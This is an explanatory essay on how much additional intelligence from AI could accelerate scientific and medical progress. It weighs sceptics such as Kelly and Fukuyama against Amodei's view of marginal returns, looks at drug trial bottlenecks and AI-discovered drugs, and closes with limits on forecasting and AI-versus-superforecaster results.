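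A more ambitious claim is that intelligence is rarely the scarcest input, so more of something else would usually help more. Fukuyama holds this view about economic growth. He points out that humanity already has more collective brainpower than ever, and that growth depends on building real objects in the material world. But adding to an abundant input can still be worthwhile. The world also has more machinery than ever, and firms keep buying more because it is profitable. To show that intelligence is not scarce, Fukuyama would need evidence of how much additional intelligence would contribute to growth, and the amount that already exists doesn't show this.

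The strongest claim is that even much more intelligence would change little. Few people defend this outright, but some texts reach that conclusion without arguing for it.

Kelly's 2008 post is the clearest example. He opens by telling readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime and closes by telling them to relax, but his arguments show only that there won't be a rush of discoveries within the first minute, day or year. If AI compressed a century of research into ten years, not much would happen on the first day. Every experiment would run at its natural pace, so Kelly would be right about ageing cells and colliders, but his readers would still see the world transformed within their lifetimes.

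Recent experience better supports Kelly's prediction about the first day. The economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that AI smarter than people is "certainly here", though its abilities are uneven, and yet the world remains much the same. If Smith is right about the technology, Kelly's "not much" was a good forecast. But it covers only the beginning, and it would be equally true at the start of a slow change or a very large one.

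Fukuyama makes a similar leap at the end of his water example. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand the political obstacles but "will have no way of overcoming them". He then says that what is missing is an implementation plan for the particular city. But working out how to compensate the losers, schedule the roadworks and finance the pipes is an intellectual task, and some officials do it much better than others. A good plan might still fail against armed gangs, but Fukuyama shows only that the task is hard, which doesn't mean that skill makes no difference to it. He also doesn't apply the strong claim consistently, since he expects AI to bring "huge productivity gains".

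Frey disputes Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, but he accepts that human-level AI could make expertise cheaper and experiments faster.

### Humans and other animals

People who believe in an intelligence explosion often answer by pointing to humans' advantages over other animals. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes many of these advantages to intelligence, especially the ability to invent technology. It predicts that smarter-than-human AI will gain much of its power in the same way.

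People had to invent the money, laboratories and legal systems that now look like outside constraints on intelligence. A troop of chimpanzees given a laboratory would not produce any science. Many clever people are poor or powerless, but their minds differ little from their neighbours'. The mental gap between people and other apes is much wider, and so is the gap in what they can do.

This is a good reason to reject the strong claim as a general rule, but a much poorer guide to the speed of progress. People with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone built a city or a steam engine. Most of the growth in human power came while brains stayed nearly the same, as knowledge and tools accumulated and populations grew. AI would not have to repeat all of that, because it starts with what people have already written down, but it would have to gather facts nobody has recorded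 the way people do.

*Think Twice* argues that a lack of thought delayed many inventions, which appeared long after people had the means to make them. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans apparently had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. People have had lenses for at least 2,700 years but microscopes for only a few centuries. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 30 bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, dates from about 100 BC, and nobody is known to have built anything as complex for another 1,400 years.

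These cases are evidence against the idea that intelligence is rarely scarce, but weaker evidence than they seem. *Think Twice* itself acknowledges that complex gears may have needed a larger or more stable society. A late invention may also have lacked buyers, skilled workers or cheap materials. The list includes only ideas that turned out to be within reach, so it doesn't show how many other problems couldn't be solved until more facts were known.

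### Better experiments and more minds

Greater intelligence could also loosen the constraint Kelly relied on most. *Think Twice* suggests that a superintelligence could choose the most useful experiments, run them faster, run many in parallel and learn more from each one. It describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If these robots were cheaper, a warehouse of them could run many millions of tests at once.

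Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time, but an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 experiments of a month each. Run one after another, they would take 83 years. If all of them were independent, a large enough laboratory could finish in a month. If they came in ten rounds, each designed from the results of the last, they would take ten months however large the laboratory was. A better scientist might need only five rounds, but those would still take five months unless somebody found quicker experiments that gave the same information.

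*Think Twice* also argues that a better mind needs less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. But they already knew his face, and somebody who had never seen him could not have learned what he looked like from 42 grey squares. The example shows that people can infer a lot from little evidence when they have prior knowledge, and Kelly's complaint was that the prior knowledge needed to understand ageing doesn't exist.

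Simulation is similarly limited, because somebody has to learn from real cells which details a model can safely omit. Once engineers have tested the laws that govern a bridge, they can design the next one by calculation, and *Think Twice* predicts that superintelligences will make more and more of biology routine in this way. Kelly's point about leaving things out does not contradict this, because an incomplete model can still be good enough for its purpose.

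The other general reply is that Kelly imagined one brilliant mind, whereas AI would be a workforce. Training a human expert takes decades, but copying a finished AI system takes only more hardware. If one copy became 10% better at its job, its owner could replace all the others with copies of it. *Think Twice* compares the effect to the Second World War, when countries developed the first ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons within six years. Its rough guess is that innovation was three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war, because governments paid for more research and more scientists worked harder.

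The wartime example partly supports Kelly. Scientists had more colleagues, money and equipment after 1939, but they were no more intelligent, and much of what they added was work. Toby Ord makes a related point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that models based on ever more efficient AI workers describe a "labour explosion" and leave out growth in intelligence. But if AI supplies both, the distinction between intelligence and work puts much less of the world beyond AI's reach than Kelly supposed. Software agents can design equipment, order materials, write to suppliers and tell technicians what to do next.

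Running more copies of an AI system and making it think faster leave two problems unsolved. First, copies of one system share its blind spots. Frey recalls that in 2023, years after computers had overtaken the best players of the board game go, researchers showed how an amateur could reliably beat top programs by steering them into unusual positions. A million copies of the same program would lose in the same way. Second, faster thinking does not make cells grow faster. *Think Twice* describes a hypothetical mind that runs ten million times faster than a human one, to which a cell culture that needs one day to grow would seem to take about 27,000 years.

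### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a believer in AI's potential, has made the most careful attempt to combine these points. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on AI's possible benefits, assumes an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He names the commentators Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the second possibility, though he doubts that they fully hold it.

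Amodei borrows from economics the concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of an input adds while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, more pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. He proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and over what period. His answer depends on five limiting factors, some of which he expects intelligence to make less restrictive over time.

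| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence might change in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Replace some animal experiments with tests on cells |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack measurements to choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors soon spoil forecasts of chaotic systems | Very little |
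| Constraints from humans | Laws govern clinical trials, and people are slow to change habits | Improve the trial system or make trials cheaper |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The third row shows how steeply returns can fall. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days.

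The list covers most of the sceptical argument, but it omits the need for new ideas. Amodei defines intelligence broadly enough to include creativity, so he assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will have new ideas. Anyone who doubts this rejects a premise of his analysis. The list also omits the unwritten factory knowledge that Frey describes, although an AI that directs people on site could learn some of it.

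Amodei, a former biology researcher, guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few broad techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of all progress in the field, and that talented researchers could find them at ten times the present rate. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also seem to come later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

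This suggests high returns to intelligence, at least in one field. But scientists can also succeed repeatedly because their laboratory is well funded or their reputation attracts good colleagues. Biologists also spent some of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does. Amodei calls his figures guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

His reasoning about delay is more useful than the figures. He is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which over ten years is the same average pace. The difference is that some chains of experiments take a minimum amount of time, which delays results without limiting how many eventually arrive. If a chain takes five years however clever its planner is, nobody will have its result after one year, but after ten years thousands of chains run in parallel could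 have finished.

Amodei applies the same caution to AI itself. He thinks AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but expects this to matter less than people imagine because other constraints will increasingly limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. On this point he is closer to Kelly than to Good. Kelly's premises are compatible with Amodei's forecast for biology, because neither thinks a cell's processes can be sped up. To reject that forecast, a sceptic has to show that the unavoidable chains of experiments are too long, or that too few of them can run at once.

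## Experiments and waiting time in medicine

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on how long the unavoidable experiments take. Drug development is a good field to check, because regulators normally approve a new drug only after trials in people. Kelly claims that the missing facts come only from slow experiments, and if that is true in any field, it should be true in drug development.

### From target to approved drug

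Drug developers usually begin with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to contribute to a disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. They test the compound in cells and animals, and then in three phases of human trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, cites a *Nature Medicine* paper's estimate that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years and costs $2 billion to $3 billion per drug.

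The table gives the rough duration of each stage and the share of drugs that pass it. The pass rates for Phases 1 and 2 are historical norms reported by ProMarket, an economics publication. The Phase 3 rate comes from *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a February 2026 essay by Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials.

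| Stage | What takes the time | Rough duration | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a compound | Thinking and laboratory work | 4 to 5 years | Varies widely |
| Tests in cells and animals | Laboratory work | 1 to 2 years | Varies widely |
| Phase 1: is it safe in a small group? | Waiting for side effects | Several months | About 50% |
| Phase 2: does it do anything for patients? | Waiting for patients' outcomes | Months to 2 years | About 40% |
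| Phase 3: does a large trial confirm it? | Waiting for patients' outcomes | 1 to 5 years | About 58% |
| Regulatory review | Reading and judgement | About a year | Most |

The trial durations exclude the time companies spend on planning, getting permissions and recruiting patients. Multiplying the three pass rates gives 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.58, or about 12%. This is consistent with Teslo's overall success rate of about 10%, since regulators reject a few of the drugs that pass all three phases.

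Thinking also matters in the trials, because researchers have to choose the dose, the patients and the outcome to measure, and a bad choice can make a good drug fail. But once the patients have taken their first dose, the researchers mostly have to wait.

### Could trials take a year?

Teslo was responding to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Amodei. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo's essay also attributes to Amodei the suggestion that trials would take one year, but in the transcript Patel says "suppose it takes a year" for the sake of argument, and the conversation moves on to computing power. Teslo is still right that the suggestion reflects a common idea, that testing should become quick if AI designs drugs that nearly always work.

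She replies that this confuses a trial's success rate with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the company still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfy the regulator and ship refrigerated vials across several states. It then has to wait for the endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures. For chronic diseases this may be disability, organ failure or death, which can take years to appear. A trial of an anti-ageing drug might have to follow many people for decades.

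Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually reliable animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, far fewer than we would expect if good predictions were enough to attract companies. Fractures are so infrequent that a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. At an 84% success rate, companies pay for about 1.2 such trials per success. Perfect predictions would reduce that to one, saving only 16%. The example is imperfect because cheap generic osteoporosis drugs already limit what a new one could earn.

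Teslo goes a little too far in treating a trial's duration as largely independent of the drug. Researchers need less evidence to detect a stronger effect. For example, researchers might run a trial of 10,000 people, half of them on a placebo, in which 1.2% of untreated people break a bone each year. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 380 fractures to confirm that a drug prevents a quarter of them, which takes 3.6 years. To confirm that a drug prevents half, they need about 65 fractures, which takes about nine months. AI could therefore shorten trials if it found much more powerful drugs, not just drugs more likely to have some effect. However, a nine-month trial would provide little evidence about harms that appear after five years.

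The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast a trial can be and the conditions that speed requires. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Infections were so common that a trial of 30,000 people recorded enough cases within months, and governments paid for factories before the results came in. Those conditions are rare for other diseases, and even with them, making and testing the vaccine took nearly all of the eleven months.

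### A worked example

Suppose that every drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for trials and review. Companies start trials of 100 candidates a year, and 10 of those eventually reach patients. The table shows the effect of three changes, each added to the last: AI makes discovery instant, AI doubles the success rate of trials, and somebody halves the length of trials.

| | Years from idea to approval | New drugs per year, in the long run |
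|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 |
| Instant discovery | 7 | 10 |
| Instant discovery, success rate doubled | 7 | 20 |
| The same, with trials and review twice as fast | 3.5 | 20, or 40 if clinics use the freed time to test twice as many candidates |

Instant discovery makes each drug available three years sooner but doesn't increase the number of drugs, because clinics can still test only 100 candidates a year. Doubling the success rate eventually doubles the number of drugs approved each year, though it doesn't make any particular drug available sooner. The increase takes seven years to appear, because until then every approval comes from a candidate that was already in trials when the success rate improved. Companies would bring out 130 drugs instead of 100 over ten years, and 330 instead of 200 over twenty.

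A higher success rate can still shorten the wait for patients whose disease has no treatment, because they need only one drug that works. If the rate rises from 10% to 20% and ten candidates enter trials together, the chance that at least one works rises from 65% to 89%. If companies try candidates one after another, at seven years each, the average wait falls from 70 years to 35, though in practice failed candidates are often dropped sooner.

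### What AlphaFold shows

Protein folding is a hard case for both sides in this debate. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 2008, Kelly mocked the story of an AI that mastered protein design within hours just by thinking. AlphaFold, whose creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, now predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough that biologists can often skip an experiment that might have taken months.

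AlphaFold could do this because it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists had been filling with measured shapes since 1971. Those facts had to come from slow experiments, as Kelly said. But once people had collected enough of them, a computer could supply many of the rest. His premise holds for the first examples of a pattern, but much less for later ones, provided the pattern exists and somebody has recorded it in a consistent form.

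Most of medicine lacks such an archive. The publication Transformer points out that there is no "Cancer Data Bank", and that the data that scientists need can accumulate only at the pace of natural ageing. Cancer treatments also have no fixed form and could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Problems about single molecules are the easiest for AI, but most diseases of old age have no single molecular cause. Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia do have one, so AI may help with them sooner.

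Even the molecular problem is only partly solved. In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Saloni Dattani and Trefethen discuss a blog post by Claus Wilke, who remembers papers from the 2000s that gave the impression that computers had solved protein docking by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Researchers were still working on both 20 years later. AlphaFold has succeeded mostly with proteins dissolved in water. Proteins that sit in a membrane, change shape or bind to a drug are harder to predict, and these often matter most to drug designers.

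AlphaFold's benefit to patients is disputed, and there is little evidence. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company launched in 2021 to develop drugs with the technology, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, it had not given a drug to any patients by the end of July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected trials by the end of 2025 and now expects them by the end of 2026. Drug discovery usually takes about four and a half years, so a company founded in 2021 would be roughly on the ordinary schedule rather than ahead of it. Isomorphic is a poor measure of AlphaFold's overall effect, because laboratories everywhere use AlphaFold's free predictions and trial registries don't record which drugs AI helped develop.

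### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Other companies started earlier, and their drugs are early evidence of how much difference AI makes. The term "AI-discovered" has no official definition, and it covers both drugs for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule and drugs for which it only sped up a search. An analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology counted 117 drugs and other treatments, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials with some help from AI. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. As of 31 July 2026, IntuitionLabs knew of none that had full approval from American regulators.

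The most advanced AI-designed drugs include GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate:Biomedicines, which started a Phase 3 trial in December 2025. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Insilico says its software found both the target and the molecule in under 18 months. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost 20. Insilico registered a Phase 3 trial in July 2026, with 320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment and an estimated start at the end of August. Even without delays in recruiting, the results can't arrive before the second half of 2027, so testing will have taken far longer than discovery.

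Several companies report similar time savings in drug discovery. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took under 12 months of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years, but its developers dropped it in 2022. BenevolentAI's eczema drug reduced neither itch nor inflammation, and Schrödinger discontinued a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment. Companies choose which fast projects to advertise, so these cases show that AI can shorten discovery but not by how much on average.

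The best-known figures on success rates come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, compared with half historically. ProMarket reports that the rate in Phase 2 was about 40%, which is typical. AI already seems able to design safe molecules that behave predictably in the body, but it has not visibly improved predictions of whether blocking a particular target will help a sick person.

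With a Phase 1 rate of 85% and the usual rates after that, about 20% of candidates would succeed instead of 12%. That would mean roughly 70% more drugs from the same number of candidates, though each would take just as long to develop. But the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, and fewer still had reached Phase 2, so the true Phase 2 rate could be well above or below 40%. Companies also decide whether to continue after Phase 1, so some of the difference may reflect their confidence or money. The newest AI systems can't have influenced these numbers much, because drugs now finishing Phase 2 began as projects years ago.

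### Ways to shorten the wait

A surrogate endpoint is an early sign, such as a change in the blood or on a scan, that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that shows how much delays matter to investors. American regulators relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

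AI could help find such signs, but somebody still has to show that changing the sign changes the disease, since it may be a harmless by-product. Bone density was the obvious candidate for osteoporosis, yet getting regulators to accept it took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data owned by different companies, weak funding for work that benefits everyone, and a slow, opaque approval process. A smarter analyst would not have removed any of these obstacles, although one who could persuade the companies to share their data might have saved years.

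Simulation would save more time if it worked. In a reply to Teslo at Asimov Press, a reader argues that she is thinking of today's narrow tools, whereas Amodei means AI at least as able as the best researchers. Such an AI, the reader suggests, might invent accurate simulations or grow organs for testing. It could then learn 100 times faster than trials allow, with 99% certainty that the results carry over to people. This is a fair objection to any argument that assumes present methods won't change.

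Nobody could know that an AI's predictions were 99% accurate without comparing them with what happened to real patients. To be 95% confident that a method is right at least 99% of the time, researchers would need about 300 correct predictions in a row. Some of those could be for past trials whose results the AI had not seen, which would take no waiting. But a new kind of treatment has no past trials, and companies keep many old results private. Trials would also remain the main source of the human data that AI needs in order to improve. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which represent people imperfectly.

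Legal requirements, rather than biology, cause some of the waiting. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. American companies usually need to file an application with the federal regulator as well. Teslo reports, based on informal interviews, that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. The magazine Persuasion reports a larger advantage, with trials 2.5 to 3 times cheaper and faster and no rise in harm to patients over 30 years. But the Australian rule mainly helps small early trials. If those took one year of the seven in the worked example, running them three times as fast would save eight months.

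Amodei agrees with Teslo about much of this. He told Patel that he expects AI to find drugs faster than the approval system can process them, and that regulators should ask for less when a drug's benefits are very clear. They disagree over how often benefits will be that clear. Teslo thinks such clarity is unlikely without many more early trials in people.

Better choices about what to test could help without any change in the law. Xanomeline, which researchers tried against Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s, unexpectedly reduced hallucinations, but it also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so its developers shelved it. Others later worked out that it was acting on similar receptors in the brain and the gut, and added a second drug, trospium, that blocks the effect outside the brain. American regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. The key idea was to combine two known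 compounds, and an AI that had read all the research might have proposed it years earlier. The combination would still have needed new trials in patients, but most of the decades of delay were not spent waiting for trial results.

### Which bottlenecks AI can ease

Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani go through the obstacles to new medicines one by one. The table condenses their discussion.

| Bottleneck | Where AI could help | What would remain |
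|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Designing proteins, finding new uses for old drugs | Little data on rare and neglected diseases |
| Animal and cell models | Simulated cells | Experiments to check the simulations |
| Showing that a drug works | Trial design, recruitment, early signs of benefit | Slow outcomes, rare diseases |
| Showing that it is safe | Models of the liver and of drug interactions | Large samples to detect rare harms |
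| Manufacturing and delivery | Combinations of cheap existing drugs | Costly new therapies that need expert staff |
| Funding | Little | Poor markets for antibiotics and tropical diseases |
| Trust | Perhaps better information | Patients who doubt the medical system |
| Ambition | Little | Governments that don't act |

AI has most to offer where data is plentiful and orderly, and only part of the first row fits that description well. Trefethen thinks it will be harder to speed up showing that a drug is safe than showing that it works, especially for preventive drugs. These are given to healthy people, who have more to lose, and a harm that affects one person in 10,000 will probably not show up in a trial of 1,000.

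Hassabis has said that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. Neither Dattani nor Trefethen expects that, though Trefethen considers himself more hopeful than the average scientist and admits that digital scientists who reason with each other could bring progress that is hard to foresee. He says the later bottlenecks are money, energy and caring, not "more intelligence per se". Egypt's experience with hepatitis C supports his view. Probably more than 10% of Egyptians had the disease, and a campaign of screening and treatment with existing drugs brought that close to zero within a few years. Other countries could buy the same drugs but have not done so.

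New treatments can be harder to deliver to patients. Baby KJ, an American infant with a rare genetic disease, received a gene-editing therapy that doctors made for him alone. Axios' *Medical breakthroughs collide with the health system* (2026) quotes the view that at today's costs he will remain "a deeply affecting N of one", meaning a trial with a single patient. No company can recover the cost of developing a drug for one person. Winston Yan of the Broad Institute, a research centre, suggests treating such therapies as procedures, like surgery, instead of as drugs. Changing how they are paid for and regulated could matter as much as finding a better molecule.

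Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, go further and argue that the main obstacle is an economy too small to support transformative medicine. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since they founded a company that aims to automate work in general. But Trefethen also thinks that some new therapies will reach most patients only if economies grow. If so, AI could do a great deal for medicine without discovering any new drugs, by making the world rich enough to pay for treatments we already know how to make.

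## How much more intelligence can extract from the same evidence

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that some uncertainty remains however well anyone reasons about the existing evidence. If people's conclusions are already close to the best that evidence allows, even a vastly more intelligent AI would do little better.

François Chollet made a similar argument in a series of posts in March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes at length. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his view, people who expect a future AI to have an IQ of 10,000 wrongly treat intelligence as something that can increase forever, like height. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which makes hardly any difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

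A guessing game illustrates such a bound. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Trying the numbers one at a time takes about 500,000 questions on average. Asking each time whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range takes at most 20. Even a much more intelligent player couldn't guarantee finding it in fewer, because no question is certain to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

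Chollet thinks clever individuals are not quite at the bound. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from tools. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't like height but calls Chollet's post "mostly wrong". The guessing game shows one weakness in Chollet's argument. The bad player needs 25,000 times as many questions as the good one, and we can't tell which of them people resemble just from knowing that a bound exists.

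Clifford Sosin, an investor whom Noahpinion also quotes, thinks evidence limits what intelligence can do. He says people have "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and use reasoning to fill the gaps. In programming, mathematics and most administrative work, the gaps are easy to fill and the answers easy to check, so a very good reasoner is "close to godlike". But Sosin thinks most of what matters comes from complex systems, where the missing facts can come only from contact with reality.

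In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he predicted. He later used much the same reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, proposing another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Astronomers had to look for both planets to find out which prediction was right.

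### Chance, chaos and hard computations

Some uncertainty remains even when people know everything relevant about a process. Suppose a loaded coin lands heads 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast chance of heads | Average score |
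|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The 0.21 is irreducible error. Anyone who has watched a few hundred tosses can get very close to it, and a superintelligence with the same record can't get below it. But the error is irreducible only for a predictor limited to that evidence. Someone who measured how fast the coin was rising and spinning as it left the thumb could predict the toss much better.

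Chaotic systems follow exact laws, but small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If a measurement is wrong by δ at the start, the error after time *t* is about δe^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches the largest that anyone can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

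If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more accurate.

A more intelligent forecaster can't change λ, which is a property of the system, and would mostly need better instruments to reduce δ. Intelligence helps as long as the measurements would support a better model of the system than the forecaster has. The formula applies only to forecasts of exact states. Forecasters can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. People who can intervene in a system may not need to predict it far ahead. A thermostat, for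 example, keeps a house warm without a weather forecast.

Other problems are hard even for someone who has all the facts, because the answer takes too much computation. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues this in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). One of his examples is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes, and nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest one and stays fast as the list grows. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. This limit is less severe in practice, because it applies to exact answers in the worst cases. A delivery company can do very well with a route that is nearly the shortest.

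### How far away is the limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit but thinks people are nowhere near it. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second. Each change carries one bit of information. The message stops after about four million bits, which encode a picture from a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth, researchers understand the other universe so well that the picture looks almost exactly as they expected.

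Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts the rule from the guessing game that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but a few million bits could in principle pick out one theory from an unimaginably large number. He complains that people assume a "bounded" quantity must have a limit of familiar size, when even the power of a supernova is bounded.

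A computational physicist's reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), argues that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, that is a millionth of a millimetre, which is too small for a webcam to record. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses the reasoner considered. To prefer it to Newton's theory, the reasoner would need other evidence, such as the oddity in Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier blamed on Vulcan.

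New evidence also matters more in the story than the moral suggests. After ten years of work on the first picture, two rival theories survive, and the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to favour one of them. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power, whereas Adams's point is that every real reasoner has to work with a finite amount.

Yudkowsky is still right that a bound can be very far away, and people do sometimes mistake their own limits for the world's. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) gives the example of protein folding, saying that human accuracy had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. It argues that people can't tell from their present understanding how random the world is. Noah Smith also thinks AI may find regularities too complicated for a person to grasp. With the coin, we can calculate the best possible score because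 we know the true odds. Nobody knows the true odds of an election result or a war, so nobody can calculate how much of the best forecasters' error is irreducible.

### A prediction that could fail

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this premise into a testable prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that also argues that AI will spread slowly, they wrote that people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they use simple automated tools.

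They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admitted they didn't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

The early results supported them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems in each of four quarterly contests from July 2024 to June 2025, though their lead in one contest could have been due to chance. Papers that claim AI victories on questions whose answers were already public are hard to trust, according to the review, because information about the answers can leak into the test. In February 2026, the professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus were still ahead, and the platform projected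 that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that avoids leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as records of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices, according to the research group Epoch AI. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters still led on every type of question in March 2026, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

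Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and that the statistical method for comparing them with newer AI scores becomes less reliable every month. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because nobody knows how well the same people would do on this year's questions with this year's tools. On the other hand, a reader of an earlier ForecastBench update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, pointed out that the test compares a single AI model with the median forecast of a group. This is a harder comparison for the AI, because some of the individuals' errors cancel out in the median.

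On the market questions, forecasters see the current market price, so anyone can match the market by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone did better. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those that had answered enough questions, 442 scored worse than the price and none reliably beat it. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. The price may already be near the limit of what the evidence allows, or the forecasters tested may not yet have found what the market misses.

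AI did better in a live contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. But while the contest was still running, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen warned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such successes are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

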